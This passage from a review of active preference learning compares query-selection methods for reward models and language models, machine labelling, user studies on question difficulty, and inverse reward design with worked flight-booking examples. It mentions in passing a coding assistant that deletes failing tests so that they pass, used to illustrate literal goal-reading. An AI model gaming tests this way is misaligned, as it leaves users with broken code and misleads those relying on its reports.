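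The rules also differ, as one selects for disagreement between 100 reward models and the other for varied responses and large reward differences. The training methods differ too. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, which did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their own online method. The other trial used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, and the lack of one may have limited how well either random or active selection could do.

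The one real disagreement is over whether selection helps when the questions come from a modern model's own responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that it adds little because those responses already make good questions. But the random version in the Google DeepMind study also used the policy's own responses, and choosing among them still helped, so a good supply of questions doesn't always make selection pointless. The two studies used models of similar size, so the acquisition rule and the training method seem more likely explanations for the difference. Running both rules in the same training system would show which matters more.

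How much time selection adds also depends on whether the system would generate the candidate responses anyway. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the extra time went on writing and scoring additional candidate responses. The Google DeepMind system writes and scores sixteen responses whether or not it chooses between them, because it also uses them to train the policy. To choose a pair, it only has to run the ensemble's small additions.

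### Uncertainty without an ensemble

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, also use direct preference optimisation, but with a rule designed to measure uncertainty. For each pair of responses, they calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the predicted difference in reward would change with each of the model's adjustable weights. They compress this list to 8,192 numbers and scale it to a length of 1, so that long and short responses compete equally. The score is

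score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where g is the compressed gradient and V is a table that records the gradients of all the pairs chosen so far. A pair scores highly if it would teach the model something in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover.

Suppose each gradient has only two numbers and the learner has chosen three pairs with the gradient (1, 0). If V started with 1 in each direction, it now has 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Another pair like the first three scores √(1/4), or 0.5, while a pair with the gradient (0, 1) scores 1. The learner updates V after each choice, so it avoids choosing similar pairs within a batch. But the score doesn't account for answer noise.

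In each round, the language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. A publicly available reward model labeled these pairs and scored the results. Lin and colleagues report that their selection rule led to higher rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers to questions, for all three models they trained (2 to 7 billion parameters). They add in a footnote that the methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and very noisy data. With Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three, their rule had lost its lead on summaries by the last round.

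A later test by other researchers was less favourable to ActiveDPO. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection on three models and three datasets, using 1,800 labels each time. The average reward was lower with ActiveDPO in seven of the nine cases, the same in one and higher in one. Most of the differences were tiny. The largest was for Llama-3.2-3B on a safety dataset, where random selection scored 8.27 and ActiveDPO 5.46.

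Each label in the test covered only one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but ActiveDPO chooses pairs without considering which objective to ask about, so the test was not quite what its rule was designed for. Vu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which multiplies a similar novelty score by the gap between the policy's current preference and the answer a separate model predicts. If the policy gives a response a 90% chance of winning and the separate model predicts 85%, the gap is 0.05 and the question is hardly worth asking, however unusual the pair. If the separate model predicts 20%, the gap is 0.7.

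This method had the highest average reward in all nine cases, but its lead over random selection was more than about half a point only on the safety dataset. The published margins of error come from repeating the evaluation, so they may understate how much a new training run would change the results.

### Where there is room to improve

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, provide some evidence about when selection helps. They trained two language models to solve maths and physics problems, in four rounds of 300 labels each. GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, supplied the labels. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The "uncertainty rule" combines entropy with low confidence about which response is better.

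| Model and test | Before training | Random | Uncertainty rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

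The uncertainty rule beat random selection in five of the six rows. It derives from the same 2024 method as the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Xu and colleagues describe the uncertainty rule as selecting pairs on which the model has little confidence, whereas the other rule selects pairs with large differences in reward. That may explain some of the contrast between the two studies, although the tasks were also very different.

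Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing questions matters more when the base model is weak. On school maths, the gap between the best and worst methods was 9 points for Llama3-8B and only 1.3 for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems. But the uncertainty rule's biggest lead over random selection, 8.4 points, was with Qwen3-4B on physics. How much a model still has to learn about a task seems to matter more than its general ability. This is only a rough guide, since choosing questions added little on competition maths for either model.

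CoAct's lead comes mainly from training on extra labels and new problems that the model generates, rather than from choosing better questions. Removing both from the Llama3-8B runs lowered the scores to 36.4, 12.0 and 13.5, which are close to or above the scores for random selection but below those for the uncertainty rule on all three tests. The extra training material added 7.2 points on school maths and about 2.5 on each of the other tests.

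### A break-even calculation

Choosing the questions with BAL-PM saved 33% of the labels on Reddit summaries. For a developer who needs 30,000 comparisons that take five minutes each, or 2,500 hours in total, the same saving would eliminate 9,900 comparisons and 825 hours of work.

The added computing usually costs little compared with the labelling it saves. Active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added 172 seconds to each cycle. If each of the 625 training steps had needed its own cycle, the added time would have totalled about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Even then, the developer would save money unless an hour on the processor cost more than 27 times as much as an hour of a labeller's time. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that human labels typically cost far more than the computing needed to choose them.

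Choosing questions is less worthwhile when people can answer them quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared video clips in about four seconds. At that speed, 9,900 labels take 11 hours, less than the 30 hours of computing. If an hour of labeling cost the same as an hour of computing, selection would save money only when each answer took longer than about 11 seconds.

Paying labellers to wait can cost more than the computing. The remaining 20,100 comparisons make 63 batches of 320. If ten labellers are paid by the hour and have to wait for each new batch, the saving disappears once the average wait reaches 79 minutes, or 8 minutes with 100 labellers. The developer can avoid most of the waiting by choosing the next batch while people are still labelling the current one, but the choice then relies on a slightly outdated model.

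Online training already requires frequent updates, so it has this delay even when questions are selected at random. The Google DeepMind system used 20,000 answers in batches of 64. If 64 people each answered one question per batch, the answers would take about 26 hours, plus the time for 313 updates. That is feasible, but it would leave little time to check label quality, which was already a problem for Ziegler and colleagues.

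The 33% saving is the least certain number in the calculation. If selection saves only 5% of the labels, it frees 125 hours, which ten labellers would use up by waiting about 8 minutes for each batch. If it does worse than random selection, as in several of the trials above, the developer pays for the computing and gets a worse model. Tuning the acquisition rule can also cancel the saving. If finding good settings takes 9,900 extra labels, the developer is back to buying 30,000.

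### When a machine can answer

In the online experiments above, models answered the questions instead of people. If such answers were good enough for real training, a developer could avoid most of the 2,500 hours without choosing questions at all. Selection and labelling would then both use computing time, and selection might use more. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random selection could complete 20 cycles, with 20 times as many labels, in the time active selection took to complete one.

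Machine labels contain mistakes, but a large number of them can make up for this. Xu and colleagues prove a result that makes the trade-off precise. If a machine gives the wrong answer with probability e, then N of its labels are worth about as much as

N × (1 − 2e)²

correct ones. With an error rate of 20%, 3,000 machine labels count as 1,080 correct labels. With 40%, they count as 120, and with 50% they are worthless. The proof assumes that the mistakes are random. A judge that always prefers the longer response makes the same mistake every time, and buying more of its labels only teaches the mistake more thoroughly.

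Machine-generated labels can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activity, on 500 original labels and used it to label more comparisons. Language models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. That is a 50% to 80% reduction in original labels, more than BAL-PM achieved on Reddit summaries, though on a different dataset and with far fewer labels. An acquisition rule should therefore have to beat random selection combined with machine-generated labels, not just random selection.

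Cheap labels can also make the choice of questions more important, because the developer has to decide which machine labels to check. To decide this, CoAct has the language model solve each problem eight times. If most of the solutions reach the same answer, the model usually treats that answer as correct and labels the pair itself. GPT-5 checks the pairs with the least agreement, along with some high-agreement pairs from problems unlike those the model has already got right. On school maths, 83% of the high-agreement labels it checked were wrong.

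Unchecked machine labels can ruin training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems, treating the majority answer among each model's own solutions as correct. The models improved at first but then collapsed, because more frequent mistakes in their solutions made the majority answers less accurate, and training on those answers led to more mistakes.

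Correcting the labels of a limited number of randomly chosen problems did not prevent the collapse, but correcting the labels that distorted training most helped. Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, which is then used as the label. If the other three are correct, training rewards the five wrong solutions and penalises the three right ones. If all eight are wrong, a correct label would favour none of them, so the false label does only half as much damage by the researchers' measure.

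This measure requires knowing the right answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it. Their method keeps the machine labels that seem reliable, requests correct labels where a correction should help most, and discards the rest. With correct labels for only 20% of the problems, it did consistently better than training on majority answers alone and came much closer to training with every label correct. Selection clearly beat random choice here because a few well-placed labels stopped errors from compounding.

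Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The results were similar, and they conclude that powerful models can replace human labellers. But their problems have correct answers that a strong model can often work out, and it cannot work out in the same way whether a particular person prefers a thorough summary or a short one. If its guesses about that person are wrong in a consistent direction, the eight solutions or several judges may all agree, and only the person's own answer would reveal the mistake.

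## Which questions can people answer well?

A question that is informative in theory is useless if the person can only guess at the answer. Most of the trials with language models could not reveal this problem because they used a simulator or old labels instead of a person. In robot learning, researchers have asked people the chosen questions and had them say how hard the questions were.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. The user's preferred speed for the robot could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range if the user answered correctly, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

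### Why one popular rule asks hard questions

The rule behind this example is called volume removal. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to teach a simulated self-driving car how a person wanted it to drive. In such work, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, and the learner has to find the weights. Their system constructed each pair of drives from scratch instead of choosing from a pool, looking for the comparison whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In simulation, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct them. The researchers also tested it with people.

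The earlier example of coverage and brevity shows what "volume" means. The first answer reduced the two models' probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.1 before rescaling. Their total fell from 1 to 0.5, so the answer removed a volume of 0.5. If the two summaries had been identical, either answer would have reduced both probabilities to 0.25. That would also have removed a volume of 0.5, but rescaling would have returned both probabilities to 0.5, so the learner would have learned nothing.

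For any comparison of two options,

expected volume removed = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the models' average prediction. The result is highest when p is 0.5, so with two options volume removal ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does and has the same weakness.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a set of identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method worked in practice because the search for the best question is imperfect. The search often stops at a pair that only scores better than similar pairs, and that pair may be more informative than the one with the highest score overall.

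They recommend information gain instead. The BALD formula subtracts answer noise, which they interpret as the person's own uncertainty when answering. The best question therefore has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give.

Suppose the reward in the kitchen example falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's preferred speed. A comparison of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then yields about 0.007 bits of information, because even a user who wants a very slow robot picks 4.9 only 55% of the time. A comparison of 2.5 and 7.5 yields about 0.74 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

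The earlier result that near-ties are more informative than lopsided pairs assumes that the models' predictions differ only slightly. At the start they differ widely, and the best questions are those on which each model is confident but different models predict different answers. Bıyık and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, and it reduced wrong answers mainly in the early questions.

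### What happened when people answered

Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people for a reaching task with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which rule had chosen them. After each question, participants rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

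Participants found the questions chosen for information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the difference between the rules was significant on both simulated tasks. After those two tasks, participants watched the best behaviour according to each rule's learned weights and significantly preferred the one learned with information gain.

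The study did not include random questions, so it shows that information gain is better than volume removal but not that it needs fewer answers than random selection. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

The rule also defines difficulty narrowly, treating a question as easy if the model predicts a large difference in reward. But two long answers about tax law may differ greatly in quality and still be hard for a layperson to compare. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of how people choose.

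### Allowing "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two options but has to pick one adds noise to the data. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tried a third answer, "about equal". They assume that people have a threshold, δ, for noticing differences in reward:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r(B) − r(A)))
P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If δ is 1, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. An "about equal" answer is therefore evidence against any reward model that predicts a large difference in either direction.

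In simulations, the third option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers in one version and used them in another. Using them improved learning in three of the four tasks, so the option did more than filter out guesses. The option still helped when the learner did not know each simulated user's threshold. However, participants in the user studies always had to choose one of the two options. Real people might choose "about equal" to avoid thinking about a hard question, which would make the answer weak evidence of their preferences.

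### Cost per question and cost per minute

Asking the fewest questions may not take the least time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with a system that learns to classify words as positive or negative. They timed people answering three kinds of question, then used simulated annotators to find how many answers of each kind the system needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column shows the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers needed.

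| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling single words, but picking one word out of four takes slightly less time overall than ranking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues propose dividing each question's information gain by the time it is expected to take, which gives bits per second. Choosing questions this way cut the total time by more than 57% compared with active learning that used only single labels.

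Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information gain. The robot stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. For example, if a minute of the user's time is worth 0.1 bits and every question takes a minute, the robot stops once no question is expected to yield more than 0.1 bits. They prove that this rule is optimal when the robot values information in this way, because information gain has diminishing returns, so the remaining questions will not become more valuable later. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others.

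Assigning every question the same cost also ignores fatigue. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time when fresh and 75% when tired. A question that splits the possible goals in half yields 0.53 bits when the person is fresh and 0.19 bits, about a third as much, when they are tired. In Bıyık and colleagues' method, a question's cost can depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen, which could account for some of this drop. They did not measure whether their participants' answers got worse, and 30 questions is a short session compared with a labeller's working day.

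The time a person takes to answer can show how strong their preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It finds that response times add the most information beyond the choice itself when the preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) relates response times to drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option clearly enough. In a simple version, increasing the reward difference from 3 to 5 raises the probability of picking the better option only from 0.95 to 0.99, but shortens the average decision by about a third. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models.

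Under the same model, people take about 1.7 times as long to decide between two equally good options as between options whose rewards differ by 3. The tie in the earlier calculation therefore gives about three times as much information per minute of deciding, compared with more than five times as much per question. For summaries, reading probably takes much longer than deciding, so the total time per question would differ less. Reading time also makes answer times harder to interpret, since a slow answer may just mean that the text was long.

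### Asking about what the person left unclear

People often show a robot what to do before it asks any questions, and they rarely attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use comparisons to fill such gaps. Their method works as follows:

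1. **Diagnosis.** The robot starts with a list of features, such as its distance from each object. A variance-based test from the team's earlier work identifies the features that the demonstrations left unclear. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and the robot treats it as irrelevant if most of the ten judgements say so.
2. **Prior.** The robot summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights. It keeps the curve for features that the person demonstrated well, makes it flat for unclear features, and concentrates it near zero for irrelevant ones.
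3. **Questions.** The robot asks the comparison with the highest information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unclear features, the chosen options tend to differ in those.
4. **Explanation.** The robot can add a message that names the unclear feature and asks the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answer as if the person had considered nothing else.

The second step matters because careless demonstrations can leave the robot confident about something false. If the mug happened to pass close to the person several times, the robot may conclude that the person wants it there. A standard learner would use its first questions to correct that belief, whereas using a flat prior discards it immediately.

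Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying a coffee cup and carrying a sharp utensil near a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They scored the robot's preferred movements using the true reward. With the new prior and no explanations, the score was on average 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after 5 questions, and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in one of the 20 versions of the tasks, where the demonstrations left two features unclear.

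Much of the benefit came from discarding misleading beliefs about the unclear features, since removing only the irrelevant ones helped less. But when the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as unclear, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

Explanations worked less well in simulation. With one unclear feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell. The answers gave information about the named feature but not about how to balance it against the others, and as its weight grew, the other weights shrank. When the researchers added explanations to standard active learning, its score levelled off lower than it did without them.

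### The user study and what the explanations did

The results were different with people. Twelve participants answered comparison questions about the coffee task under four conditions, with the standard or the new prior and with or without explanations. Each condition had two tasks of 10 questions, so each participant answered 80 questions. A simulated teacher had provided the demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The study therefore tested the questions and explanations but not the robot's ability to find the gaps.

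After 10 questions, the new prior and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts. Together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, they lowered the average from 24.7 to 17.6 with the standard prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the new one. But participants showed no significant preference for any of the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

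The results from simulated users may understate the value of explanations, because those users considered every feature even without one. Real people probably overlook some features, so an explanation that reminds them of those features can improve their answers.

However, the reminder may change what people say they want. Suppose path A keeps the mug one unit farther from the person than path B does, but one unit closer to the laptop. The user gives the laptop a weight of 2 and the person a weight of 1. Considering both, the user picks path A 27% of the time. If the robot reminds them to focus on the distance to the person and they comply, they pick it 73% of the time. If they ignore the reminder and pick path B, the robot treats the answer as evidence that they want the mug closer to the person.

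Merker and colleagues' study could not show whether explanations push people towards preferences they don't hold. Before each condition, the researchers told participants the four goals, including keeping the mug away from the laptop and the person, and then scored the robot against those same goals, so an explanation that named the laptop reminded participants of an instruction they had just received. To test whether explanations change preferences, researchers could let people choose their own goals and have some explanations name a feature they don't care about, such as the distance to an apple on the table. If the robot then learned to avoid the apple, the explanation would have created that preference.

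## How can a stated instruction serve as evidence of the intended goal?

People usually start by telling a system what to do, rather than by comparing options. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating that instruction as evidence of the intended goal, whereas a literal system treats it as the whole goal. On this account, an instruction is informative about what its writer wants in the situations they had in mind, and much less so in others.

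In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. When the robot meets lava, a literal reading of the reward function gives it no reason to go round. But Alice could have written the same function whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, because both goals lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava.

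The coding assistant that deletes failing tests makes a similar mistake. A programmer who asks it to make the tests pass pictures it repairing the code, and adding "without deleting any" would not change those repairs. Leaving the words out is therefore only weak evidence that deletion is acceptable.

### From a written reward to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment. Let s be the reward function the designer wrote and r a candidate for the one they intended. Let V(s, r) be the reward, as measured by r, that the robot would earn in the training environment if it acted on s. The likelihood is

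P(s | r) = e^(β V(s, r)) / Σ e^(β V(s′, r)),

where the sum covers every reward function s′ that the designer could have written. The rationality β sets how reliably designers choose well. At β = 0 they pick a reward function at random, and at high values they almost always pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | s) ∝ P(s | r) × P(r).

Suppose one candidate penalises lava heavily, another ignores it, and they agree on everything else. If the training environment has no lava, V is the same for both whatever Alice writes. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and the posterior odds between the two candidates are the same as the prior odds.

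The sum in the likelihood is hard to compute because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward function that Alice could have written. It can't skip the sum, because the total differs between candidates for the intended goal. One approximation sums over only a sample of the possible reward functions. Another solves the training environment once, using Alice's reward function, and treats the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger the more the robot trusts Alice to design rewards well.

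Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally.

The method also helped when the reward could be gamed. In this version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain during training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A reward function based on either sensor would have worked in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

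In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The robot was then learning from behaviour based on the classifier's labels, so it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched that behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be.

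### The overnight flight

Inverse reward design learns from whatever reward function the designer happened to write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead turns the design process into a series of questions. Each offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

In the paper's example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The table shows three flights that fit the example.

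| Price | Overnight | Stops | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | 1 | 6 + 3 + 5 = $14 |
| $7 | Yes | 0 | 7 + 3 = $10 |
| $8 | No | 1 | 8 + 5 = $13 |

Alice first writes a reward function that counts only the price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She notices the stop and adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The assistant now picks the $7 flight she wants, so she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and on a later trip the assistant books one that she would have paid to avoid.

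Inverse reward design alone can hardly detect the gap. Suppose the learner is given her other preferences and assigns equal probability to an overnight flight costing her $0 or $3. She could have written any of three reward functions, each leading to a different flight. The $7 flight is the best choice in both cases. With β at 1, the probability that she writes the reward function leading to that flight is 0.98 if overnight travel costs her nothing and 0.94 if it costs her $3. After updating on the function she wrote, the learner assigns the $3 cost a probability of 0.49, down from 0.5.

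The learner therefore asks Alice to choose between two other reward functions. Both ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 overnight flight, while the other also penalises overnight travel and leads to the $8 day flight. Each flight has one stop, so the stops cancel out and the question depends on whether avoiding the night is worth $2. With two options and β at 1, the likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model:

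P(picks day flight | $0) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12
P(picks day flight | $3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73.

Alice picks the reward function that leads to the day flight. The posterior probability that overnight travel costs her $3 is then

0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

If she had picked the other one, the probability would have fallen to 0.23. The expected information gain from this question was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.02 bits from seeing which of the three reward functions she wrote.

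The result depends on how reliable the learner thinks Alice is. If β is 0.5, the same answer raises the probability only to 0.70.

### Why ask about second-best options?

Both reward functions in the question are wrong because they ignore stops, which the learner already knows Alice dislikes. Ignoring stops removes the $7 flight from the comparison and leaves two flights that she wouldn't otherwise choose between.

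Knowing only someone's favourite reveals little about their other preferences. If an assistant has 100 flights to choose from and always buys the one it ranks highest, the most it can learn from a designer who never makes mistakes is which flight is best. That provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, whereas picking out one of a million equally likely reward functions takes about 20 bits. Comparisons between pairs can eventually reveal the order of all 100 flights, which provides up to log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

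Lindner and colleagues' method avoids questions that don't affect the choice of the best policy. This suits a robot that will stay in the same environment, but Alice's assistant will see different flights on the next trip, and the kind of flight that is second-best today may then be the best available. Questions about inferior options are worth asking if the options are likely to change.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question:

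- **Discrete queries** list a few complete reward functions. The learner builds the list one option at a time, adding whichever raises the information gain most. Choosing 5 options from a pool of 100 this way takes at most 500 calculations, whereas checking every possible list would take 75 million.
- **Feature queries** fix most of the weights and let the designer set the rest. The learner might fix the price and ignore stops, then ask Alice how heavily to penalise overnight travel.

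A discrete query can be hard to answer if its options differ in many ways at once. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a feature query as a slider that Alice moves while watching how the assistant's behaviour changes. But her answer is only as informative as those changes. With the three flights above, any overnight penalty greater than $2 leads to the $8 flight, so the slider would reveal no more than the comparison did. With more flights to choose from, the booking would change at more points along the slider.

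Designers could also compare flights or robot movements directly, as in the preference learning described so far. Mindermann and colleagues argue that there are usually far fewer reward functions than possible behaviours to search through. The behaviour shown is also the best one under some reward function, which should make it easier to understand than a random movement.

### What the simulations showed

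Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-booking task with 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid where a robot had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. Each task had 20 features. In most of the experiments, the learner started with a million equally likely reward functions and asked 20 questions, which a program answered using the likelihood above. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments.

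To isolate the benefit of small questions, they first chose the options at random and reduced the number of candidate goals to 10,000. They compared these questions with plain inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from all the reward functions at once. They repeated plain inverse reward design 20 times, although it normally runs only once. It did better on the first question, because a designer who has every option can indicate the best behaviour directly. The small questions had lower regret after as few as five questions.

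Choosing questions for information gain improved the results further. With five options per question, this method did substantially better than random questions and plain inverse reward design. Its advantage over random questions grew with time, probably because a random question was unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remained. Building each question's list of options one at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

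Feature queries worked well even when the designer set only one weight. They worked best when the learner chose both which weight to ask about and what values to fix the others at, but choosing only which weight to ask about still gave good results and took less computation.

The questions can also be simpler than the goal. In one test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, while every reward function in the questions was a weighted sum of features. The learner could still infer the interactions, because it learns from the behaviour each reward function produces. However, when it was built on the wrong assumption that the goal was also a weighted sum, its estimates became confident but it did badly.

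The simulated designer made the task easier than a real one would. The learner always knew how reliable the designer was, and the true reward was one of its candidates except when it wrongly assumed a weighted sum. Larger discrete queries also looked better than they might with people, because the simulated designer compared many reward functions as reliably as a few. Mindermann and colleagues list user studies as future work.

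### Choosing the situation as well

None of these questions could help with lava that never appears in the training environment. However many reward functions Alice compares, the behaviour they produce there will never involve lava, so the learner has to show her a new situation.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward function that works in one environment. The system then searches for another environment where a revised reward function would provide the most information about the intended one, asks the designer for that revision, and repeats the process. It represents its belief about the goal as a set of sampled reward functions, which it reweights after each revision.

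In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane. With a simulated designer, the method led to better driving in new situations than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Some of the useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function caused a crash.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions over four rounds. They counted the cars' faults on new roads, such as collisions and driving off the road. The reward functions written for environments chosen by information gain led to the fewest faults on average. The experts also rated some of the proposed situations as clear failures even though the car broke none of the fault-checking rules, for instance when it narrowly missed another vehicle.

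This is better evidence than a simulated designer can provide, because nobody gave the experts a true reward to follow. But He and Dragan warn that the system can propose only situations that its simulator can generate. If the simulator has no lava, the system still won't ask the designer about it.

### Acting before the uncertainty is gone

An assistant often has to act before it has asked enough questions. Suppose Alice's assistant still thinks overnight travel is equally likely to cost her $0 or $3 on top of the fare, and it is choosing between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 day flight that are otherwise the same. The overnight flight has an average total cost of $7.50, so an assistant that minimises average cost will book it. It would make the same choice if it were certain that overnight travel cost her $1.50, so its uncertainty has no effect on the choice.

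A risk-averse assistant gives more weight to the bad possibilities. One way to do this is to choose the option with the best worst case. The overnight flight could cost Alice as much as $9, so the assistant books the day flight for $8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava in this way, because some of the reward functions in its posterior penalised lava heavily.

The worst-case rule needs a common reference point for the candidates' rewards. Rewards are the negatives of the costs, so the first candidate gives the overnight flight −6 and the day flight −8, while the second gives them −9 and −8. The rule picks the day flight because its worst case is −8, compared with −9 for the overnight flight. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's rewards makes them 1 and 2, which leaves its ranking of the flights unchanged. But the worst cases become −6 for the overnight flight and −8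 for the day flight, so the rule now picks the overnight flight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for measuring rewards. If every candidate assigns zero to the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the robot's average behaviour in training as the reference point worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. The researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

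Caution can also make a robot miss good things. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected follow-up questions to be essential.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines caution with questions. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches, asks about reward functions in each environment of a batch, and updates its posterior before the next batch arrives. Meanwhile it plans cautiously. One of the planning rules maximises

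average reward − c × variance of the reward.

Before Alice has answered any questions, the variance for the overnight flight is 2.25. If c is 1, the assistant treats the flight as costing $7.50 + $2.25 = $9.75 and books the day flight. If c is 100, it treats the overnight flight as costing $232.50 and would pay up to that much for a day flight, even though flying overnight costs Alice at most $3 more than the ticket price. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant would never pay more than $9.

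Liampas tested the method with simulated answers on 12 × 12 grids. Subtracting the variance with c = 1 worked better than with c = 100 and better than two versions of the worst-case rule. It made the outcomes more predictable, but the agent earned much less reward while it was unsure of the goal. Its reward caught up with that of an agent without any caution only when that agent was performing almost perfectly. The tests show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious, but lower variance is only an indirect sign of how much harm caution would prevent.

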